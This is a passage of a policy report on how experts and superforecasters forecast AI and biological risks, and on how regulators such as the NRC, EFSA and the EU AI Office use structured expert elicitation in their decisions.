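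The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The superforecasters' median doubles from the first column to the second, while the virologists' rises by a third, very close to the pooled estimate of 1.3 for the core tasks. The virologists greatly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, but they may have best estimated how much a language model helps. This remains uncertain because the trial's range for the core tasks also includes a doubling.

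The same forecasters had estimated the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results of the trial and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Such a small revision is defensible, because the trial covered one route to an outbreak with one generation of models, and the question also counted accidental laboratory leaks, which may involve no beginners. But nobody will be able to tell from the events of 2028 whether the revision was an improvement, because a year without such an outbreak has a probability of 99.7% on the first estimate and 99.8% on the second. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, which the institute describes as greater consensus. Some of this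 may be conformity, since the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results.

The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with language models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the 2025 rate, predicting 27%, and then expected very little growth over five years. Repeating the trial would show whether they overcorrected.

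### Tests that AI systems passed early

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Most thought it would take until after 2030 for AI to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in virology experiments. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could match a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

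The participants in the laboratory trial also had access to o3, so a model that matched leading virologists on a written test was among those that gave beginners no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. An expert forecasting the trial has to predict what inexperienced people will do with a model as well as what the model can do, whereas forecasting a test score requires only the second prediction.

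The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

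This miss is less serious than it sounds, because two extra problems look like years of progress on such a small set. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

In a later wave of the survey, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast the "80% time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research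 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a public survey on AI progress in 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. One participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, overestimated test scores somewhat and underestimated revenue by a lot. She notes that people usually make the opposite errors. Revenue is a rough measure of practical usefulness, so these results also count against the idea that forecasters generally exaggerate AI's real-world effects. The evidence for such exaggeration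 comes mainly from one biology trial.

In mid-2025, LEAP asked forecasters how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. It asked again about nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the rise came from forecasters changing their minds rather than from a change in who took part.

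One-off surveys don't offer that reassurance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether experts were responding to evidence or repeating an old habit of predicting such AI in 15 to 25 years. The 2047 date fits that habit, but the 2061 date doesn't, since it was more than 40 years away.

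### Experts against superforecasters

The most ambitious comparison of experts and superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later with the other group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

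Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to reach agreed forecasts. The two groups ended far apart on AI, with the median AI expert putting the chance of it causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster putting it at 0.38%.

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence impartially. They suggest that participants instead looked for support for their existing views, because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for the distant future. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly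 extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

Some participants gave simpler reasons, saying that the discussion was spread over dozens of questions and that many people had lost interest by the time the two sides met. People also dropped out. In an account of the tournament's results on biology, Williams reports that 14 specialists in biological risk completed the survey at the start and only seven completed the one at the end. Because the organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, she warns against treating these specialists as representative of their field.

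Williams also describes an inconsistency. The specialists gave engineered pathogens a higher chance of causing mass deaths than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Either some participants had not connected their overall estimates with their estimates for specific routes, or the specialists were considering routes that the organisers hadn't asked about. A risk model with explicit steps would have shown which explanation was correct.

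In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Those answers could lead either side to conclude by 2030 that it was wrong, but they can't show who is right about 2100.

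### Scoring the near-term forecasts

By 2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
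| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a joint probability about 65 times higher than the superforecasters' would. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

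The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million, and the experts 0.60 million.

In each of these examples, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate when change was fast and less accurate when it was slow. The superforecasters' success in predicting the laboratory trial fits this pattern, because their forecasts were low and so was the result. A regulator told that one group "beat" the other should therefore check whether the questions favoured that group's usual expectations. The experts do not always expect faster change,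 however. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The institute relies heavily on superforecasters, so it had no obvious reason to favour this result.

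Participants did less well when compared with two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The typical participant beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical participant by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no change would also score well on catastrophes until one occurred.

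### From near questions to distant ones

The most accurate short-term forecasters in the tournament did not agree about long-term risks. Agreement among them would have given a regulator some reason to follow them. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. Skill may still help with distant questions, but these results don't show whose distant forecasts to trust. The questions about 2030 will allow a better test.

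Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events much nearer than 2100, which is more than seven decades away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

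Forecasting skill may not even carry over to a different kind of question about the near future. AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Humans may not have the same weakness, but questions about interventions are conditional, and a good record on unconditional questions doesn't guarantee accurate answers to them.

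Forecasts of smaller harms can provide some evidence of how well experts judge the larger risks. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031. The experts also predicted that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute can soon check these cybercrime forecasts, which concern the same kinds of harm as the larger risks.

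Authorities that use such checks need to watch for errors that cancel out. Suppose a panel estimates a 20% chance that AI will gain some ability by 2028, and thinks the ability would add 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster. The expected increase is 1 point. If the ability does arrive by 2028 but adds only 1 point, the panel underestimated AI progress and overestimated its effect on risk, but got the overall increase right. An authority that learns of the new ability and corrects only the first estimate will put the increase at 5 points, five times the actual figure.

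Something like this may have happened with biological risk. In the 2025 study, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The AI model o3 did so by April 2025. Months later, the 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial still gave a median of 0.3% for almost the same event in the same year. The two panels had different members, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But an authority that had switched to 1.5% when o3 passed the test would have been using a figure five times higher than the next panel's estimate.

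## How do regulators use expert elicitation, in other fields and for AI?

Regulators have used expert elicitation for decades where serious accidents are too rare for past cases to show how likely they are. Their records often show who ordered a study, what the experts had to estimate, and which decision the estimates informed. Researchers have produced many such estimates for AI, but no regulator is known to have based a decision on one.

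### Accidents at five nuclear power plants

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first calculation of how likely severe accidents at commercial reactors were and how much harm they would do. One of the reviewers' main criticisms was of how it treated uncertainty. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, two official investigations recommended that the NRC make more use of such calculations. The NRC later had specialists reassess the risks at five plants of different designs, and published the results in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150.

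The analysts had far more uncertain quantities than they had time to put to experts. They chose those that mattered most to the result and had no widely accepted data, such as how often the seals on cooling pumps fail and how large the leaks are. They set up seven panels of 3 to 10 people, and mixed representatives of the nuclear industry with academics and people from the NRC and its contractors. The work took several steps:

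1. Specialists in decision analysis trained the experts, warned them about overconfidence, and had them practise on questions with known answers.
2. The experts spent one to four months preparing their analyses, during which they could run calculations and look for more data.
3. Each panel met to discuss its members' methods. The experts did not discuss their actual estimates, so that nobody would adjust a figure in order to conform.
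4. Two analysts, one trained in elicitation and the other familiar with the subject, interviewed the experts, nearly always one at a time.
5. The analysts combined the answers with equal weights, and each expert checked the record of their own judgments.

In the AI malware workshop described earlier, the experts had seven and a half minutes to estimate each task privately. That workshop was only a pilot, but comparing it with a nuclear regulator's elicitation gives an idea of how much preparation the regulator considers adequate.

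A computer then drew values from the experts' distributions and ran them through a model of each plant. In one example, the average frequency of damage to the reactor core was 4.5 per million years of operation. A hundred identical reactors would have one such accident about every 2,200 years on average, so analysts could not have estimated this frequency by counting accidents. The NRC warns that estimated risks of 1 in 10 million per year or less need particular caution, because events that the analysts did not study could easily pose a greater risk.

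The study went through two drafts. The first, in 1987, drew 55 sets of comments totalling about 800 pages, as well as reports from three review committees. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, the formal procedure was a response to criticism of the 1975 study and to one committee's comments on the 1987 draft. The NRC's *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report* explains that the agency ordered another peer review of the second draft because it expected the findings to play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents. In the final version, the staff advised readers to stop using the results of the first draft.

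NRC staff used NUREG-1150 as a reference when guiding operators' examinations of their own plants, ranking safety problems, planning inspections and comparing the five plants with the agency's safety goals. The NRC stated that the study was "not the sole basis for making plant-specific or generic regulatory decisions", which also had to reflect existing rules, costs and legal considerations. In 1995, the agency adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters as far as the state of the art allowed. The NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025) describes this as a complement to the older approach of checking a design against fixed requirements.

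The link between the experts' estimates and the rule is clearer in a later case. The NRC asked experts how often pipes of different sizes would break and cause a reactor to lose its coolant. It used their answers to choose the break size at which the requirements in a proposed rule on emergency cooling would change.

NUREG-1150 is an imperfect model for AI because it left out sabotage. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a plant. Three of the four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice can involve people who intend harm.

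### Earthquakes and levels of rigour

For earthquakes, NUREG-1150 used the results of two separate expert programmes. The NRC funded one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the electricity industry's research institute sponsored the other. NRC staff considered the two equally valid, so they published two sets of earthquake results for the same plants.

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the industry institute later supported a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for such studies in 1997. The procedure's goal is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, so a panel has to show where most informed opinion lies, how it is spread, and which outlying views are still defensible.

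The procedure gives people different roles. Proponent experts make judgments and defend them against challenges. Resource experts explain particular data or models without interpreting them. Technical integrators question both groups, then build the final distribution without the proponents. An expert therefore can't shift the result toward their own view just by refusing to give way, but the result depends heavily on the integrators' fairness.

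An organisation can choose among four levels of rigour. This is how the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes them:

| Level | Who does the work | Workshops | Peer review in the original scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team of integrators | None required, limited interaction | Late in the study |
| 2 | The same, with resource and proponent experts | Up to two | Late in the study |
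| 3 | A larger team of integrators with a leader, plus resource and proponent experts and a data team | At least three | Throughout |
| 4 | A separate panel of evaluators, with a team that leads the discussion and combines the results | At least three, for all participants | Throughout |

The choice of level depends on how much the answer matters for safety, how strongly specialists disagree, and how much money and time are available. Since an update in 2018, all four levels have required peer review throughout, so reviewers can point out a missing model or a badly run workshop while the team can still fix it.

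The NRC built the procedure into its guide on earthquake hazards at reactor sites, and Level 3 studies now cover every operating nuclear plant in the United States. The procedure is still uncommon for other hazards.

Sometimes the applicant runs the panel instead of the regulator. When the Department of Energy applied for a licence to bury highly radioactive waste, it used expert elicitation to support its estimate of the probability of volcanic activity. The NRC had already published an acceptable procedure for such elicitations. The EU's rules on AI are closely similar in that a developer assesses the risk of its own model, but the Department, unlike AI developers, knew in advance how the regulator expected it to choose and question the experts.

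### The NRC's general standards

In 2011, the heads of the NRC told its staff to write guidance on formal expert judgment for the whole agency. According to an NRC staff paper, such judgment was appropriate only when data were sparse, the subject was too complex to model accurately, and the consequences for safety or regulation were significant. The staff interviewed colleagues, who said that experts in past studies had often understood the question differently. The staff tested draft guidance in three projects, published it as a white paper in 2016, and revised it in 2024.

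The NRC guidance sets these requirements, among others:

- The panel must represent the breadth of the technical community, and its members must speak for themselves rather than for their employers.
- Experts must disclose possible conflicts of interest and be willing to have their names publicly connected with their judgments.
- All the experts must have access to the same data, and must receive training on bias and probability before they give estimates.
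- Peer reviewers must check both the technical content and the procedure.
- The final report must document the inputs, the method, the results and their limitations.

A typical panel has four to six proponent experts, far fewer than the 272 people in Saeri and colleagues' study. The NRC warns that a large panel can make workshops unmanageable, because every member has to understand and question the others' reasoning. A survey doesn't have this limit, but its participants can't question each other in the same way.

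Under the guidance, staff should also collect data instead of using elicitation when they can, and they should not choose a panel just because it is cheaper. When an applicant's evidence is inadequate, the reviewer should ask for more rather than rely on judgment. For example, if an AI developer has records of how often users get past a safeguard, a regulator applying this principle would ask for them before asking a panel to estimate the rate.

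Such guidance is not law. The NRC states that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presents the opinions of a task force and is not binding either. The earthquake procedure has more practical force because the NRC's reviewers use it when they examine applications.

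### Food safety and plant pests

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives the EU's institutions scientific advice, and the European Commission and member states decide how to act on it. EFSA's 2014 *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* divides the work between the scientists who need an estimate, a steering group that plans the study and selects the experts, and a group that runs the elicitation. This division makes it harder for someone who wants a particular answer to choose experts who will give it.

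*Review of SEE guidelines*, a comparison of manuals on structured expert elicitation, lists three methods in the EFSA guidance: Cooke's classical model, a version of the Delphi method, and the Sheffield method. In the Sheffield method, experts first give private judgments, then discuss them with a facilitator and try to agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would reasonably hold after listening to everyone. This produces a single distribution without a mathematical pooling rule, but a dominant speaker can distort the result more than in a written exercise.

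Expert estimates helped the EU choose its priority plant pests. EU law requires the Commission to identify the quarantine pests that could do the most serious economic, social or environmental damage. EFSA used expert elicitation to estimate how much of a harvest each candidate pest would destroy or spoil, how fast it would spread, and how long it would go unnoticed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre combined these estimates with other data in an index. In 2019, the Commission adopted a list of 20 priority pests, including the Japanese beetle and *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees.

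The estimates contributed to a decision that imposes costs on member states, which have to survey for these pests every year and prepare contingency plans. The three stages also separated the questions. Biologists estimated the spread and the losses, economists and other analysts compared different kinds of damage, and the Commission took responsibility for the list.

### Ice sheets and the IPCC

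Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall began the best-known elicitations on sea-level rise as scientific research, and no regulator commissioned them. They turned to experts because computer models of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets left out or poorly represented some of the ways ice can collapse, and they published their first study in 2013. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* (2016) credits their use of Cooke's classical model with easing scientists' suspicion of expert elicitation.

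In a larger study published in 2019, Bamber, Aspinall and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea level under two levels of warming. These are the combined answers for the year 2100:

| Warming above pre-industrial temperatures | Median contribution of the ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, used this study in its sixth assessment in 2021 but kept the results separate from its main projections. For very high emissions, the main projections gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. A second range of 0.63 to 1.60 metres, marked as low confidence, also drew on the elicitation and on a model in which tall ice cliffs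 collapse.

The additional evidence raised only the upper end of the range. In the summary that governments approved, the IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. An engineer planning a car park by the sea might use the main range, while one planning a nuclear power station could allow for the higher one. If the IPCC had merged the two ranges, neither engineer could have seen which part depended on the less certain evidence.

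This case is the most relevant to AI research so far, since independent researchers have also organised most of the AI panels. It shows that an official body can use a study it did not commission. But the IPCC could compare the experts' answers with ice-sheet models, and no similar models exist for several AI risks.

### What the AI Act asks of developers

Article 55 of the AI Act sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must:

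- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The article does not require an expert panel or a numerical probability. Providers can show that they comply by relying on the Code of Practice or by other means. Most leading American and European developers signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

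That chapter has signatories gather information from sources other than tests of the model itself. It lists expert interviews or panels as example methods, but a company may choose others, such as literature reviews or incident data, instead. The depth of the work should match the level of risk.

Signatories also commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or just in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could therefore comply with estimates that nobody can compare. One company's "moderate" may mean a 1% chance of €10 billion in damage (an expected €100 million), and another's a 20% chance of €50 million (an expected €10 million).

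Forecasting has a more clearly defined role. Signatories divide risks into tiers, often based on what a model can do, and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may take into account surveys and combined forecasts made with other companies. They must justify their estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties. A survey like the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP could provide evidence for such an estimate, but companies are not required to use one.

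The Code does not set a minimum number of experts, rules for choosing or training them, or a method for combining their answers. A company could interview three sympathetic consultants and say it had consulted experts. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, decides whether that counts as state of the art. The guidance from nuclear safety and EFSA shows what a stricter standard could contain.

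AI researchers already cite some of that guidance. Murray and colleagues use the NRC's 2016 white paper to support using experts where historical data are scarce. They present their method as a way to do the risk modelling that the Code emphasises.

### How the Code's drafters collected opinions

Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the Code, while the AI Office organised the consultation. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

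Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the feedback form for that draft, asked them to choose one of four ratings for each measure:

- it should be removed entirely
- it needs substantial editing or clarification
- it needs light editing or clarification
- it is close to where it needs to be

They could also explain the rating, propose improvements, and suggest an indicator for measuring success. The questions about the list of systemic risks covered what makes a risk systemic and which risks the drafters should add first. Each answer could be up to 500 characters long (roughly 80 words), except those on transparency and copyright, which could be up to 2,000.

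The form gave the drafters structured feedback, but it was not an expert elicitation. It had no questions about how likely a harm was or how far a measure would reduce it. Each organisation submitted a single answer on behalf of all its representatives, so an association of hundreds of companies counted the same as a single professor. A respondent could choose "removed entirely" because they thought a measure was useless, too expensive, or in the wrong chapter, and the drafters could learn which only from the written explanation.

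The participants commented on successive drafts, and the drafters revised the text. A Delphi study also runs in rounds, but its participants revise their own estimates, and here they had none to revise. Commenting and redrafting is a reasonable way to write rules that people can follow, though it does not produce an estimate of risk.

### The scientific panel and enforcement

The AI Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. Under Article 68, its members must have expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A Commission regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members. NUREG-1150's organisers, by contrast, put industry representatives on their panels for balance. The EU's rule reduces conflicts of interest but excludes the people who know the models best, so the panel depends more on the AI Office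 obtaining information from companies.

The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The panel must describe the relevant facts and give its reasons in the alert. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate.

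The Commission decides how to respond to an alert, which does not itself take a model off the market. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

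An elicitation could help the panel decide whether to send an alert. For example, if 12 members separately estimated the chance that a new model would enable a major cyberattack, ten of them might give a figure above 5%. Those estimates alone would be unlikely to satisfy Article 90, but the facts on which the members based them might. The Act does not require the panel to use elicitation, and it sets no probability above which the panel must send an alert.

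The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early October 2026, no known decision showed how the Commission treats a company's risk estimates.

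In 2025, the AI Office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, with separate contracts for modelling and evaluating the four risks specified in the Code. If the contractors elicit probabilities for these models, their work will be the closest AI counterpart to NUREG-1150, because an authority will have paid for estimates it needed.

### International, British and American bodies

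The International AI Safety Report began with the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The report summarises published research and describes where experts disagree. The 2025 edition, for example, reported that opinions vary greatly on how likely people are to lose control of AI in the next several years.

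The report's organisers did not ask the contributors for separate probabilities and combine them, so the report is not an elicitation. They had an unusually strong group for one. Governments would have learned from anonymous answers to a few questions whether "vary greatly" meant a range from 1% to 5% or from 0.01% to 50%. On the other hand, headlines about the average might have drawn attention away from the rest of the report.

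The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that mainly tests models and studies safeguards. Unlike a regulator, it cannot make rules or impose fines. None of the AI elicitations in the earlier sections is known to have guided any of its decisions.

A 2022 US federal law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and in 2024 RAND published one for the Department of Homeland Security that included AI. The government had commissioned expert analysis, which is broader than expert elicitation. No federal agency is known to have acted on RAND's later Delphi study of AI law and policy.

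California offers a clearer example of expert advice affecting a law. The governor asked a group of academics and policy specialists for a report on the most advanced AI models, which they published in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener then amended his AI safety bill in line with their recommendations, and the governor signed it in September. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The group based its advice on a review of evidence and experience from other industries, not on a panel's probability estimates.

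### Use, citation and overlap

A regulator has used an elicitation if the record connects its results to a decision, as with the proposed rule on emergency cooling. Citation is weaker, because an official can add a study to a footnote after making up their mind. Overlap means only that a study and a rule favour the same thing. By this standard, the main AI studies have had little documented effect:

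| Study | Closest known link to regulation | Known use in a regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues, 27 measures | Written partly to inform the Code, and overlaps with it | None |
| Schuett and colleagues, safety practices and thresholds | Overlaps with rules on audits and thresholds | None |
| Murray and colleagues, risk modelling and cyberattack estimates | Designed with the Code's four risks in mind | None |
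| Saeri and colleagues, 24 risks | Draws policy implications for governments | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risks | Estimates the effect of possible legal safeguards | None |
| Romanosky and colleagues, legal measures | Assesses options for American policymakers | None |
| Lorenz and Fritz, simulated panels | Proposes a faster method that authorities could use | None |

"None" means that no use is known. Officials read many things they never cite, and conversations at conferences leave no public record.

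The survey by Uuk and colleagues is the study that most appears to have influenced the Code, though the evidence is circumstantial. The experts surveyed strongly supported incident reporting, risk assessments and outside scrutiny, and all three appear in the Code. One of the researchers also helped to draft the Code, though Uuk and colleagues describe the two projects as unrelated.

The survey results of Uuk and colleagues came too late to influence the AI Act, which is dated 13 June 2024 and already required providers to report serious incidents and assess systemic risks. Uuk and colleagues held the workshop on their list of measures on 14 June, ran the main survey in August, and published the results on 14 November, the same day as the first draft of the Code. The published results could have influenced the later drafts, and the feedback form let participants attach supporting documents.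 But no known record shows that the drafters changed a measure because of the survey.

Another, simpler explanation for the overlap is that the Code's drafters could have drawn on the same sources as Uuk and colleagues, who took their measures from existing proposals. Their sources for third-party audits include 2023 documents from the White House and the British government, so governments had already suggested such audits before the experts supported them and a similar measure appeared in the Code.

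Suppose incident reporting had a 95% chance of appearing in the Code if the survey had no influence on the drafters, and a 97% chance if it did. Its appearance would then multiply the odds that the survey influenced them by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, which is almost no evidence. Stronger evidence would be an unusual measure that was missing from the first draft, scored highly in the survey, and then appeared in a later draft with a reference to the results.

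## When should a regulator act on the results?

Researchers disagree about whether governments should use expert probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction when restricting what people may do. They accept such forecasting as research and as a tool for private companies.

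### The case against using extinction probabilities

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and none of them works for extinction:

- Past cases: An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction through AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps to estimate whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.
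- A tested theory: Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones and calculate how big an impact would ruin global agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
- A track record: Someone who has predicted many elections correctly deserves some trust about the next one, but her record is no evidence of skill at estimating the chance of extinction.

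They illustrate the problem with track records by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. An evaluator would need on the order of 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be confident of telling from their scores which forecaster is better. These numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred in the example has a true probability below 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions and all the events were that rare, about a thousand questions might be enough with the logarithmic rule, but nobody has that many scored forecasts of rare AI disasters.

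Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could end the world are more likely to study or forecast the risk.

### Probabilities that nobody states

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. Hickman discloses working for the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automated summary of the piece, stated probabilities also make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately.

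A government that refuses to state probabilities still relies on them. Suppose a safeguard costs €400 million a year and protects against a disaster that would cost €100 billion. A minister's decision to reject the safeguard as too expensive makes sense only if it would lower the annual probability of the disaster by less than 0.4 percentage points, even if she never mentions a number. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes something similar in food safety, where scientists make subjective judgments whenever they choose a model, a scenario or a default safety factor.

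This reply shows that the minister needs a belief about whether the safeguard's effect is above or below 0.4 points, but not that a panel's estimate is better than her own. Narayanan and Kapoor would tell her to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A good policy should also work if the risk is high.

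Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers it inadequate to describe uncertainty only in words. Officials may take a word like "unlikely" to mean different probabilities. But numbers can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the estimate were about a thousand times lower.

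### Where the objection holds

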